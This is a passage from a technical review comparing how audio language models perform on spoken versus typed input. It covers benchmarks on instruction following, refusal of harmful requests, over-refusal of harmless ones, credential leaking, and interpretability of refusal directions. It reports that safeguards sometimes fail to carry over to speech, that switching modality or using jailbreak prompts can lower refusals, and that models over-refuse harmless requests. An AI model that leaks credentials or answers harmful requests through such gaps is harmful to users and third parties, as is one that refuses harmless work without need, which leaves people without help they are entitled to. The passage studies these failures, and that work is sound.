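Siegel also provides weak evidence that real human speech generally lowers scores compared with synthetic speech. The largest reported drop, 21.5 percent, is for GPT-Realtime with written replies, which scored 24.2 percent with human recordings and 29.4 percent with synthetic versions. The drop is actually about 18 percent, or five points, because 21.5 percent is how much higher the synthetic score is. No other model's score changed by more than about two points, or eight of the 385 conversations. When GPT-Realtime replied aloud, it scored slightly higher with the human recordings.

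The synthetic versions may also differ from the original recordings in more than the voice, because Gosai and colleagues made them from Whisper transcripts, which can lose hesitations and unclear words.

### Progress since GPT-4o

OpenAI's scores on Audio MultiChallenge have roughly doubled. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that GPT-4o Audio Preview passed 25.4 percent of the conversations when replying in writing, and GPT-Realtime-2 passed 48.5 percent when replying in speech. GPT-4o Audio Preview scored 23.2 percent with spoken replies on Scale AI's *AudioMultiChallenge* leaderboard, so the like-for-like gain is slightly larger, at 25 points. Some of that gain may be because the speakers chose conversations that GPT-4o failed.

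GPT-Realtime-2 achieved its score at its highest reasoning setting, while the default is low. The score was 13.8 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-1.5's across all four abilities, which OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) wrongly describes as a 13.8 percent gain "for instruction following". Instruction retention alone rose much more, from 36.7 to 70.8 percent, according to *Model Drop*, from the newsletter handyai. All these results are for spoken requests, so they show that models follow spoken instructions better than they used to, but not whether they now follow them as well as typed ones.

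### Instructions that don't carry over

Instructions to use capital letters, bullet points, quotation marks or JSON have no meaning in a spoken reply. SpeechInstructBench includes spoken requests for capitals, JSON and a row of six asterisks, and it can score them only because the replies are in writing. It would not be an error for a voice assistant to ignore such a request when replying aloud.

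Test designers deal with this by leaving some requests out, as VoiceBench does. *MiMo-Audio* (2025) describes a spoken version of MultiChallenge that leaves out conversations with many mathematical symbols, tables or web addresses. MultiChallenge is the text benchmark on which Audio MultiChallenge is based.

Other constraints apply equally to written and spoken replies, such as staying under 20 words, including a keyword, listing exactly three items or ending with a set phrase. A test limited to these could compare text-to-text with speech-to-speech directly, but it would need to check the audio itself. Audio MultiChallenge grades the text that a model produces alongside its speech, so a model could write the required phrase and mispronounce it without losing a point.

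Some instructions make sense only in speech. A user can ask an assistant to speak more slowly, or to stay quiet while they read out a phone number. *Instruct-FD* (2026) tests whether full-duplex models follow instructions about when to interrupt, when to make a brief sound of acknowledgement and when just to listen. Freeze-Omni, an open model, scored zero in many of the scenarios and no higher than 25 percent in any. These instructions have no typed version to compare with, so a model with no speech–text gap could still fail to follow them.

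## Do models refuse the same requests when they are spoken?

A model that refuses a typed request for help stealing a neighbour's identity should also refuse when the user says it aloud. Results conflict on whether models do this, partly because people mix up the refusal rate, over-refusal and cross-modal consistency.

Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, such as a question about how to shoot a portrait in low light. A model can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything, so the refusal rate means little on its own. Cross-modal consistency is the share of requests on which the model makes the same decision whether the request is spoken or typed.

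Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests when they are typed and 90 when they are spoken. The gap in refusal rates is zero. If the model answers the same 10 requests in both forms, it is fully consistent. But if it answers 10 typed requests and a different 10 spoken ones, it has decided differently on 20 of the 100. Unrelated mistakes in the two forms would produce about 18 different decisions. In general, for refusal rates *t* in text and *s* in speech, the share of changed decisions must lie between

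|*t* − *s*| and the smaller of *t* + *s* and 2 − *t* − *s*

A user whose request is refused in speech or text can try it again in the other form. With 20 changed decisions, that user can get answers to 20 of the requests instead of 10.

### Plainly harmful requests

The best matched data come from *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on harmful requests from 20 categories, including violence, financial crime, hate speech and hazardous medical advice. Seven models received each request as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied accents, ages and emotions and sometimes background noise. GPT-4o-Audio received only the spoken versions. The team synthesised the speech and dropped any clip in which Whisper transcribed more than 5 percent of the words wrongly. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the replies. The table shows refusal rates in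 percent, and "thinking" marks versions that reason before they answer.

| Model | English, text | English, clean speech | English, varied speech | Chinese, text | Chinese, clean speech | Chinese, varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 99.4 | 98.5 | 98.2 | 97.9 | 96.3 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 98.6 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 98.7 | 98.9 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.0 | 98.2 | 98.1 | 98.3 | 97.8 | 97.4 |
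| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 96.7 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| MiMo-Audio | 93.3 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 93.3 | 92.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 | 92.2 | 91.5 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 84.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.5 | 92.1 | 92.3 | 90.5 | 93.5 | 91.0 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 97.0 | 97.3 | – | 97.2 | 94.7 |

The models refused spoken requests almost as often as typed ones, or more often. In English, clean speech changed the refusal rates of the five open models by one percentage point or less. Gemini 3 Pro failed to refuse 17.5 percent of the typed requests and 7.9 percent of the spoken ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that the Gemini models refuse more often when requests are spoken, but Gemini 3 Flash did so only in English. In Chinese, it refused 4.4 percentage points less often with varied speech than with text, the largest drop in the table.

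The study reports averages, so it doesn't show how many individual decisions changed, but the formula above gives limits. Kimi-Audio changed its decision on at most 2.1 percent of the English requests when they came as clean speech. Gemini 3 Pro changed its decision on between 9.6 and 25.4 percent.

Prompts written to get around a model's safeguards lowered refusal rates in both text and speech, so these results apply only to plain requests.

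### Fairness and secrets

Declining can also be the right response to a question about people. One part of *VoxSafeBench* asked models to choose between two people who were identical except for a label such as sex, race or marital status, and counted a reply as fair if the model stayed neutral or declined to choose.

When questions were spoken instead of typed, the two Gemini models' share of fair replies fell by 4 to 25 percentage points, depending on the language and the kind of stereotype. On English questions about who suits an occupation, Gemini 3 Pro's share fell from 56.4 to 31.5 percent. Accents and noise seem to have had little effect, because most models scored about the same with clean and varied speech. Kimi-Audio's share rose on English questions about criminality, from 25.9 percent when they were typed to 73.9 percent when they were spoken.

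The low scores also partly reflect the wording of the prompt, which pushed the models to pick someone. When the team added an explicit neutral option, the average share of fair replies rose from 24.0 to 35.2 percent.

The largest differences between text and speech involved credentials, such as account numbers, passwords and the keys that programs use to log in to a service. The models received a credential along with a request to repeat, format, check or save it. The table shows the percentage of the time they leaked it, averaged over English and Chinese.

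| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 23.9 | 77.7 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.5 | 89.8 | 90.1 |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8 | 62.9 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni, thinking | 67.0 | 61.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6 | 69.5 | 68.8 |
| MiMo-Audio | 81.2 | 74.9 | 75.6 |
| MiMo-Audio, thinking | 81.5 | 74.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | – | 60.9 | 58.4 |

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that safeguards for credentials do not transfer reliably from text to speech. This describes the Gemini models well. The five open models protected credentials poorly in both forms, but they leaked 3 to 7 points less with clean speech than with text.

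When asked to identify content such as credentials, Gemini 3 Pro was right about 74 percent of the time with text and 77 percent with clean speech, so its problem wasn't a failure to recognize them. It also leaked more of the test's personal secrets, such as facts about someone's health or relationships, when the input was spoken: 8.0 percent with text, 37.3 percent with clean speech and 45.0 percent with varied speech.

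The rule is that a model should never restate a credential, even if the user has just supplied it and wants it read back, so a "leak" isn't always harmful. But the rule was the same for text and speech, so it can't account for a rise of 54 points.

### When only the sound signals the risk

The second tier of *VoxSafeBench* tests requests whose wording is harmless but which become risky because of the speaker's voice or the background sound. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone asks about a stigmatised illness while other people are audible nearby. Even when reminded that the voice and background might matter, Gemini 3 Pro took account of a child's voice in only 39.5 percent of cases, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. These rates may be slightly low, because a cautious reply earned no credit unless it mentioned the child.

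The models could often tell that the speaker was a child. Qwen3-Omni correctly told children from adults 90 percent of the time when asked directly, but it took account of the child's voice in only 0.5 percent of its replies. Gemini 3 Pro took account of the speaker being a child in 39.5 percent of its replies, and in 85.0 percent when told so in writing. This shows that a model can act on a fact given in writing and ignore the same fact when it is conveyed by sound, though it isn't a speech–text gap in the strict sense.

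### Measuring consistency

Two studies offer consistency scores, but neither score is clearly the share of requests on which a model makes the same decision.

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, report a "cross-modal safety inconsistency" of about 31 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 22 percent for Phi-4-Multimodal. They presented 1,400 harmful requests from 14 categories as text and in one synthetic voice, and counted only replies that showed the model had understood the request. They describe the score as the relative loss of safety from text to speech but give no formula. That sounds like a fall in an average, so we can't conclude that Qwen2-Audio changes its decision on 31 of every 100 requests.

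The researchers also measured the toxicity of unsafe replies, meaning how offensive the language was. Phi-4's replies were slightly more toxic when the request was spoken, and Qwen2-Audio's were slightly more toxic when it was typed. Toxicity is a poor measure of harm, because instructions for fraud can be polite. Qwen2-Audio gave unsafe replies to 14 percent of requests about financial crime, with a toxicity score of 0.14, but its score was 26.9 for requests involving hate speech, where 12 percent of replies were unsafe.

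In a small check, the language model that judged the replies agreed with a human, one of the study's co-authors, on only 68 percent of the safety labels, so judging errors could easily explain the nine-point difference between the two models.

Pan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Omni-SafetyBench*, define their score precisely, but it measures something else. They turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms, most of which include images or video, and gave each model an average safety score between 0 and 1 for each form. The consistency score is

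consistency = e^(−5σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the 24 averages. A model scores 1 if it is equally safe, on average, in every form.

Unified-IO2 was the least safe of the 11 models tested, with an average safety score of 0.30, but also the most consistent, at 0.83, because it did badly in every form. VITA-1.5 scored about twice as high for safety, at 0.61, but only 0.42 for consistency. Under the consistency formula, these scores correspond to standard deviations of about 0.04 for Unified-IO2 and 0.17 for VITA-1.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on both measures, with 0.78 for safety and 0.82 for consistency.

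Since the score compares averages, a model could reach 1 while refusing different requests in each form. A low score could also come entirely from the images and videos, so it isn't evidence of a speech–text gap.

*AHELM* (2025), a broad test of 14 audio models, can't provide the missing comparison because its safety test uses only spoken requests. It would help to have a two-by-two table of whether a model refuses the same requests when typed and when spoken, like the earlier table for Qwen2.5-Omni's answers to logic puzzles. Repeating the typed requests with small changes would then show how much of the disagreement is ordinary instability in the model's decisions.

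### What OpenAI has published

The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) directly compares text and speech. OpenAI turned its existing text safety tests into speech and scored transcripts of the model's spoken replies. The card has two sets of results, shown here in percent.

| Measure | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, main results | 95 | 93 |
| Harmless requests not refused, main results | 81 | 82 |
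| Safe replies, appendix | 99 | 100 |
| Harmless requests not refused, appendix | 89 | 91 |

OpenAI concluded that refusals carried over well from text to speech. In both its main results and its appendix, the scores for text and speech differ by at most two percentage points. Whether requests were typed or spoken, the model refused harmless ones more often than it complied with harmful ones. In the main results, it refused 19 percent of harmless typed requests and 18 percent of harmless spoken ones. The appendix gives different numbers, which is odd because it describes the method in almost the same words, and neither table gives the number of requests.

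These results are for a 2024 model. ChatGPT also had a separate moderation model that checked transcripts of the user's speech and the assistant's replies and could block a reply, so a refusal in ChatGPT didn't always come from GPT-4o itself.

The system card for GPT-Live, from July 2026, has no such comparison. OpenAI compares the new voice models only with the ones behind its earlier Advanced Voice Mode. On synthetic spoken requests about illicit behaviour, the safety score rose from 0.63 to 0.97, and on requests from real users it rose from 0.74 to 0.97. (For the requests from real users, the card describes transcribing the audio before generating the reply, which leaves it unclear whether the model worked from the sound.)

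The size of these gains is hard to interpret. OpenAI built the test from real users' requests, focusing on cases that the old models handled badly, so a new model that was no safer overall but failed on different requests would also score higher. OpenAI also tested GPT-Live with delegation switched on, so some of the safe replies may reflect the training of the text model behind it. The card gives no over-refusal score, so it doesn't show whether the new models also refuse more harmless requests.

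### Refusing harmless requests

Background sound can make a request harmless as well as risky. For example, asking for the quickest way to kill someone might be harmless if a video game is playing in the background. *AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining speech that seems harmful by itself with background sounds that give it a harmless meaning, such as those of a kitchen, a farm or a sports match. Human annotators judged 92.0 percent of a sample of clips harmful without the background sound and 95.3 percent harmless with it.

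The 12 models refused between 17.8 and 66.2 percent of the harmless clips. The team also reports a score that combines over-refusal with the refusal rate for the speech alone, which makes it possible to work out that refusal rate. These are the results for three of the models, in percent:

| Model | Refused speech alone (harmful) | Refused speech with background (harmless) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 83 | 18 |
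| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 83 | 66 |
| GPT-Audio | 42 | 43 |

Qwen2-Audio and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite were equally good at refusing the harmful clips, but Gemini refused more than three times as many harmless ones. On average, GPT-Audio refused about as often with the background sound as without it.

A written description of the background lowered over-refusal in all 12 models. Asking GPT-Audio to think about the whole scene before answering lowered its over-refusal rate from 43 to 18 percent, but that kind of prompt might also make a model more likely to answer harmful requests. A system prompt that stressed safety instead raised refusals of the harmless clips to as much as 100 percent.

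Yang, Chun and colleagues didn't test a version with both the request and the background in writing, so their results show that models make poor use of background sound, but not that models over-refuse more in speech than in text. The GPT-4o system card compares over-refusal in speech and text and reports almost no difference, but it covers only one model, from 2024.

### Why the results conflict

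The 2025 survey by Yang and colleagues concludes that audio models often accept harmful spoken requests even when they can refuse similar typed ones. *VoxSafeBench* found almost no drop in refusals when requests were spoken. Newer models probably explain some of the difference. The survey relies on VoiceBench, in which LLaMA-Omni refused far less often when requests were spoken, and most of the models in *VoxSafeBench* are much newer. The survey also reports that audio models are considerably less safe than the text models they are built on, but that comparison includes any damage from speech training as well as the effect of speaking the request.

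However, progress can't explain the conflicting results for Qwen2-Audio. In VoiceBench, it refused nearly all harmful requests, whether spoken or typed, but Aloufi and colleagues found that it refused only 46 percent and was markedly less safe with speech.

VoiceBench took its harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of malicious instructions, whereas Aloufi and colleagues included topics such as misinformation and political controversy, where a model can often give a harmless answer without refusing. They counted such answers separately from refusals. Qwen2-Audio refused 46 percent of their requests and gave harmless answers to another 42 percent, so counting both as refusals would raise its rate to 88 percent.

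Misheard requests can move the result in either direction. Suppose a model refuses 80 percent of the harmful requests it understands, whether they are typed or spoken, and answers the rest. It understands all 100 typed requests but only 70 of the spoken ones, and it gives a confused, useless reply to the other 30. Its apparent safety then depends on how testers count the confused replies:

| How confused replies count | Text | Speech |
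|---|---|---|
| As safe, because they contain nothing harmful | 80% | 86% |
| As compliance, because they contain no refusal | 80% | 56% |
| Not at all | 80% | 80% |

The same behaviour can therefore make speech look safer, much less safe or no different. VoiceBench's method counts confused replies as compliance. Pan and colleagues leave them out, as do Aloufi and colleagues. This is better but still imperfect, because the spoken requests that a model understands may be simpler than the ones it mishears. The fairest comparison would use only requests that the model understood in both forms.

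Reply length may also matter. Wang, Liu and colleagues noticed that models under adversarial prompting tended to give longer, more detailed unsafe answers to text and gave short refusals more often to speech. Their judge marked a reply unsafe if any part of it contained usable harmful detail, and a long reply is more likely to include some. This might explain why Gemini 3 Pro seemed safer with speech on plain requests too, but it's only a guess because they don't report reply lengths. If it is right, the replies to speech really are less harmful, but not because the model recognises harm better in speech.

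Some tests ask a model to classify a request as safe or unsafe instead of responding to it. These tests can show a large speech–text gap even when the model refuses typed and spoken requests at almost the same rate. MiMo-Audio labelled 12.3 percent of the harmful English requests unsafe when they were typed and 81.0 percent when they were spoken in clean audio. For Kimi-Audio, the share fell from 77.4 percent when typed to 58.5 percent when spoken. Yet both models refused nearly all of these requests in either form.

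## Why does the gap arise inside the model?

When a model answers a question correctly in text but wrongly in speech, its processing of the two must diverge somewhere between the encoder and the reply. One explanation is that the model's internal representation of the speech never gets close enough to that of the text. Another is that it does, but the later layers make worse use of it. A third is that speech is harder to process because it arrives as a long stream of tokens that each carry little meaning. All three could be true of one model, and different models seem to fail in different ways.

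### Do speech and text look alike inside the model?

At every layer, a model encodes each token as a list of several thousand numbers. The list works like an arrow in a space with that many dimensions, and researchers compare two arrows x and y in two ways:

cosine similarity = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Euclidean distance = ‖x − y‖

Cosine similarity depends only on the directions of the two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Euclidean distance is the distance between the tips of the arrows, so it also depends on their lengths. The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine similarity of 1 but are 5 units apart.

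For each question, Xiang and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the speech frames and, separately, those of the text tokens. They then measured the cosine similarity and distance between the two averages at each layer of the eight models they trained. Both increased with depth. The researchers conclude that speech and text become more alike in direction but less alike in magnitude, which may preserve what is specific to each.

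The distance between speech and text may grow simply because the vectors that represent them tend to get longer in later layers. In LLaMA-Omni, Hsu and colleagues measured typical lengths of about 5 at the eighth layer and 40 or more at the last. If two vectors both grow eightfold while the angle between them stays the same, the distance between them grows eightfold too. Each layer also rescales its input before using it, and after rescaling, the lengths for speech and text in LLaMA-Omni's last layer differed by only about 5 percent.

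Direction looks more relevant to the gap. Xiang and colleagues compared cosine similarity with the size of the gap in each model at five points in training. Similarity accounted for 75 percent of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.75) in models trained with LoRA, the lighter method, and 39 percent in models trained with full fine-tuning.

These figures are only correlations, and training time alone could produce them. As the LoRA version of Llama 3.2 3B trained, its gap fell from 53.2 points to 30.6, and its speech and text representations grew more similar. Anything else that improved steadily during training would also correlate with the gap. The result for full fine-tuning may be weaker because its gaps ranged only from 9 to 23 points, compared with 16 to 53 for LoRA, and a narrower range usually lowers R².

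An average over a whole question can hide a badly encoded word, so Xiang and colleagues also matched each text token to the most similar speech frame. The matched frames came in nearly the same order as the words, although nobody had trained the models to align them. The Alignment Path Score is the average similarity of these matches over all text tokens and layers. Using this score raised R² from 0.75 to 0.81 for the LoRA models and made little difference for the others. Xiang and colleagues call token-level alignment the key mechanism in how these models understand speech, but a rise of 0.06 across 20 saved versions of four models is limited evidence for such a strong claim.

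They also tested whether alignment affects the answers. In each question, they turned the three speech tokens that matched the text worst to point in the same direction as their text counterparts. In a separate test, they changed only the length of the arrows. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on SD-QA, VoiceBench's set of 553 short factual questions.

| Model | Text | Speech | Speech, direction corrected | Speech, length corrected |
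|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 53.2 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 47.9 | 38.9 | 40.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 43.6 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 41.1 | 36.5 | 32.9 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 58.8 | 35.1 | 36.0 | 33.3 |

Correcting the direction helped four of the five models, while correcting the length helped only one. The two LoRA models gained 3.4 and 1.6 percentage points, which the study reports as relative gains of 7.52 and 4.19 percent. The smaller gain amounts to nine questions. The fully fine-tuned Llama got worse.

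The correction also takes information from the typed question, which makes the gains hard to interpret. In one example, a model mistook "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered that people there speak English. After the correction, it answered "Breton", which looks like a repaired transcription error. In another, the model recognized a question about the biggest wasp correctly but named the wrong species until the correction, so recognition errors don't explain every case.

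Training experiments provide better evidence that alignment matters. In *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026) connected speech to a text model whose weights they froze, so any improvement had to come from how the speech was represented. The system answered 23.3 percent of one set of spoken questions correctly. When they also trained it to represent matching speech and text similarly in the middle layer, the score rose to 30.7 percent. Doing this at the input instead gave 21.7 percent, slightly below the original score. TARS, the training method from Wang and colleagues, also rewards internal similarity, but it rewards similar answers as well, so its success can't be attributed to alignment alone.

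### Can similar representations lead to different answers?

Hsu and colleagues argue that alignment isn't enough. They used centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares patterns of similarity instead of individual arrows. CKA calculates how similar each word in the spoken question is to every other word in it, does the same for the typed question, and scores how well the two patterns match. A score of 1 means the patterns are the same, even if one whole set of arrows has been rotated or enlarged.

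In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the speech and text patterns were dissimilar in the early layers and much more similar in the middle ones. Scrambling the order of the text tokens weakened the match, so the match depends on comparing corresponding words. A check that compared whole questions instead of individual words was less convincing, because only Qwen2.5-Omni on SpeechMMLU met all of its criteria.

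Hsu and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the answer as it forms. This technique converts a model's internal state at any layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. The answer margin is the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer. On a yes-or-no question, a margin of 0.4 means the model assigns a probability of 70 percent to the right answer and 30 percent to the wrong one.

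Over the last six of Qwen2.5-Omni's 28 layers, the average text margin was 0.14 higher than the speech margin on the 233 logic puzzles that the model got right only from text. On the 107 it got right only from speech, the speech margin was 0.23 higher. The spoken and typed versions of a puzzle can therefore look alike in the middle layers and still lead to different answers.

This shows where the answers separate but not why. Hsu and colleagues sorted the puzzles by whether the model got them right, and a model that gives the right answer will usually favour it by the last few layers. Also, when they measured probabilities against the model's whole vocabulary instead of just the two possible answers, the difference between the two groups disappeared on the puzzles about who is lying, which account for most of this model's gap.

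High similarity in the middle layers may also hide small but important losses of information. In their study of entity binding, Hsu and colleagues suspect that the encoder blurs word boundaries. If so, the spoken and typed versions of a puzzle could look much the same in these layers even though one name is unclear in the spoken version.

Making speech representations more like text can even lower accuracy. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted them at the input layer to have the same average and spread as text, accuracy on the puzzles fell from 62.3 to 46.8 percent, which is worse than always giving the most common answer for each type of puzzle. The same adjustment at the last layer lowered accuracy to 61.2 percent. The adjustment is crude and probably damaged the content, so the result doesn't count against training a model to align speech with text. It does show that speech representations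 can match the overall statistics of text without carrying its meaning.

### A transcript inside the model

The logit lens also shows that some models turn speech into text internally. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) examined models trained on sequences that switch between speech and text partway through a sentence. The models were not trained to transcribe speech, but in one based on Llama 3.2, the written form of the word being spoken was among the ten most probable tokens in at least one layer for 62 percent of words. After "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the word "London" appeared in the middle layers before it had been spoken.

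The internal transcript contains mistakes. It can start with part of a word, such as "king" for "kingdom", and complete it as more sound arrives. Sometimes it settles on the wrong word, such as "line" for "lime". Models with more complete transcripts tended to have better factual knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.70), but the team did not test whether changing the transcript changes that knowledge. The team also notes that the gap should be small if these models already work in text, but it isn't. They suggest that transcription errors, the computation spent on transcribing, or the length of the speech might explain this.

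There is causal evidence that models use this text. Billa removed text information from the internal states of speech models and found that they needed it to do the tasks. Ultravox behaves almost exactly like a cascade. When it and a cascade with the same backbone both misjudged the topic of a news story, they chose the same wrong topic 96 percent of the time. In 81 percent of these shared errors the transcription was correct, so the mistakes came from the backbone's reasoning and would probably have happened with typed text too.

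If the gap arises because models struggle to extract words from sound, supplying the words should remove most of it. TextPro-SLM gives its backbone a transcript and a single vector representing how the words were spoken. Cui and colleagues measured the gap against the backbone's text score and found an average of 0.7 points for TextPro-SLM across six sets of questions, compared with 3.1 for Qwen2.5-Omni. On maths, where long reasoning matters more, the gaps were 5.0 and 19.7 points, respectively.

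However, an unmodified backbone given the same transcripts had an average gap of 3.6 points on the six sets, slightly more than Qwen2.5-Omni's. Much of TextPro-SLM's advantage on those sets must therefore come from its training, which taught it to reproduce the original backbone's answers. Cui and colleagues didn't test the unmodified backbone on maths, so it isn't clear how much of the larger improvement there comes from the form of the input.

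### Does the length of speech cause the loss?

Ye and colleagues counted an average of 3.32 text tokens per second of English audiobook recordings. Qwen2.5-Omni uses 25 frames for each second of speech, about 7.5 times as many, so each frame carries much less meaning than a text token.

Ye and colleagues tested whether this matters by varying the number of speech tokens per second from 50 down to about 2 while keeping the bits per second constant. Their frozen text model answered spoken questions best at around 4 to 6 tokens per second, slightly above the rate of text. The best scores were up to four times the worst. At 50 tokens per second, the system transcribed speech well but answered questions poorly, so missing information can't explain the low score.

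The test is limited in an important way as an explanation of the speech–text gap, because the model also replied in speech tokens. Changing the rate therefore changed the length of both the question and the answer, and some of the loss at 50 tokens per second may come from producing a very long reply. Length doesn't always hurt replies, though. In *Can Speech LLMs Think while Listening?*, the spoken reasoning was much longer than the written reasoning but about as accurate.

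A frozen model also can't adapt to longer input. When Ye and colleagues stretched the embeddings of typed questions, accuracy stayed above 50 percent between 0.8 and 2.2 times the normal length. Qwen2.5-Omni's speech input is far outside that range, yet the model loses only a few points on general-knowledge questions. When Hsu and colleagues repeated every word of a typed question eight times, the same model's accuracy on SpeechMMLU fell from 73.9 to 51.2 percent. Its speech input is also about eight times as long as the original text but lowers accuracy much less, presumably because the model has trained on speech and not on repeated words.

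The newer Qwen3.5-Omni uses 6.25 frames per second, less than twice the rate of text, and has a small gap in conversations. That fits the length explanation, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed between the two models.

### Attention spread over too many frames

The length of spoken input could cause errors through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token contributes to what the model computes next. Attention weights add up to 1, so a model that spreads them over hundreds of audio frames may give too little to the few that matter. Each layer has many attention heads, which assign their weights separately. Hsu and colleagues counted the tokens needed to cover 90 percent of each head's attention just before Qwen2.5-Omni answered. For the median head, this count was 2.2 times as high for speech as for text in the middle layers, and 3.7 times as high in the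 last six layers.

Some spreading of attention is unavoidable when there are more tokens to attend to. Among spoken puzzles, attention was about equally spread whether the model favoured the right answer or the wrong one. If scattered attention caused the errors, it should have been more spread out when the model favoured the wrong answer.

Hsu and colleagues also intervened directly by concentrating the attention that the last six layers already gave to speech onto fewer frames, without changing the recording. They labelled the two possible answers X and Y and measured how strongly the model preferred one over the other. This preference grew in all four versions of the test, which swapped the labels and the order of the instructions. Spreading out attention to text weakened it.

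So attention in the late layers affects how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other. But a stronger preference for the wrong answer also counts as an increase, so the test doesn't show that focusing attention makes the model more accurate. The largest increase changed the odds between the answers by only about 3 percent. The model also often switched to the opposite answer when the team swapped the labels, so it was responding partly to the letters X and Y and not only to the puzzle.

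### What shortening the speech repairs

Another way to test the effect of length is to shorten the speech and see which answers improve. Besides playing the puzzles faster, Hsu and colleagues trimmed the silences and merged similar speech tokens inside the model. The table shows how many questions Qwen2.5-Omni answered correctly from the shortened speech after previously getting them right only from text. The two runs used different instructions and limits on reply length, and the last column covers all 1,000 puzzles in the second run.

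| Change to the speech | Repaired, first run (of 178) | Repaired, second run (of 233) | Change in overall accuracy, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played 1.2 times faster | 61 | 113 | +2.2 points |
| Silences trimmed | 68 | 104 | +1.3 |
| Speech tokens merged | 26 | 99 | −1.5 |
| Replaced with a Whisper transcript | – | 181 | +10.0 |

The three changes to the audio repaired nearly half of the errors, but each also broke between 126 and 154 answers that had been right. None changed overall accuracy by more than chance could explain. Merging tokens shortened the whole input by 44 percent but didn't help, although it may also have blurred the content. Only the transcript clearly improved accuracy.

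Playing the recordings faster fixed 48 percent of the puzzles the model had solved from text but not from speech, and only 25 percent of those it had got wrong in both forms. This difference is consistent with the model's instability on these puzzles, and it doesn't show that the length of the speech caused the errors.

### Which explanation fits which model?

The four models that Hsu and colleagues studied don't all have the same fault. This table compares each model's middle-layer similarity with its gap, in percentage points, from the study's main results.

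| Model | Speech–text similarity in the middle layers | Gap on SpeechMMLU | Gap on the puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Clear | 3.3 | 12.8 |
| MiniCPM-o | Clear | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Very weak | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | High almost everywhere | About 59 | About 12 |

Poor alignment best explains the gap in Qwen2-Audio. Its similarity scores in the middle layers stayed at or below 0.13 on both tests and rose only near the final layers. The small gap on the puzzles doesn't contradict this, because the model does badly on them in text too. Billa's results also fit this explanation, since Qwen2-Audio agreed with a matched cascade much less than Ultravox did.

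Xiang and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the same model, Qwen2-Audio. They found that its cosine similarity rose with depth and that its speech frames matched the text tokens roughly in order, much as in their own models. Both findings can be true, because two averages can point in similar directions, and words can line up in order, even if the relationships among those words differ. Whether Qwen2-Audio counts as "aligned" therefore depends on the measure. Correcting the direction of its worst-matched tokens recovered less than one point of a 24-point gap, so the kind of misalignment that Xiang and colleagues measured explains little of the model's loss.

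The evidence suggests that the gap in Qwen2.5-Omni arises in the later layers, and that misheard names add to it on the lying puzzles. MiniCPM-o follows a similar pattern, but even when it answered a spoken question wrongly, its late layers still favoured the right answer on average, though less strongly than with text. The scoring software could not read many of MiniCPM-o's answers, so some of these errors may be formatting failures.

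LLaMA-Omni shows why similarity between speech and text patterns is an unreliable measure of quality. Its patterns matched fairly well in nearly every pair of layers, yet it had the largest gap of the four models on SpeechMMLU. Every speech layer matched the same text layer best on that test, so the similarity seems to reflect something general about the input rather than the content of a particular question.

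These findings all come from models that were already trained. Hsu and colleagues note that speech training with too few reasoning problems could produce the same patterns, and that testing this would require models trained on matched data. Weak late layers may therefore result from how developers trained the model.

### Where does refusal come from?

Researchers can look for refusal inside a model in a similar way. They average its internal activity over harmful requests, which it mostly refuses, and over harmless ones, which it mostly answers. The difference between the two averages is called the refusal direction. The further a request's representation lies along this direction, the more the model tends to refuse.

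*Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) examines whether the refusal direction matters where the sound enters the model or later, in the language model that developers had already trained to refuse. Foo and Lee tested five models, built on three backbone families, with 588 pairs of harmful and harmless requests in a synthetic voice. For each model, they measured how much more likely it was to start its reply with a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", than with an agreement, such as "Sure".

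In all five, this preference depended most on the refusal direction in the middle and later layers of the language model. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction accounted for 7.10 units of the preference at layer 16 of 28, but only 0.013 where the audio joins the language model. A direction that Foo and Lee calculated from typed requests had almost the same effect on spoken ones. This suggests the model inherits much of its refusal behaviour from its text backbone. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) also reports that refusal directions from text carry over to other kinds of input.

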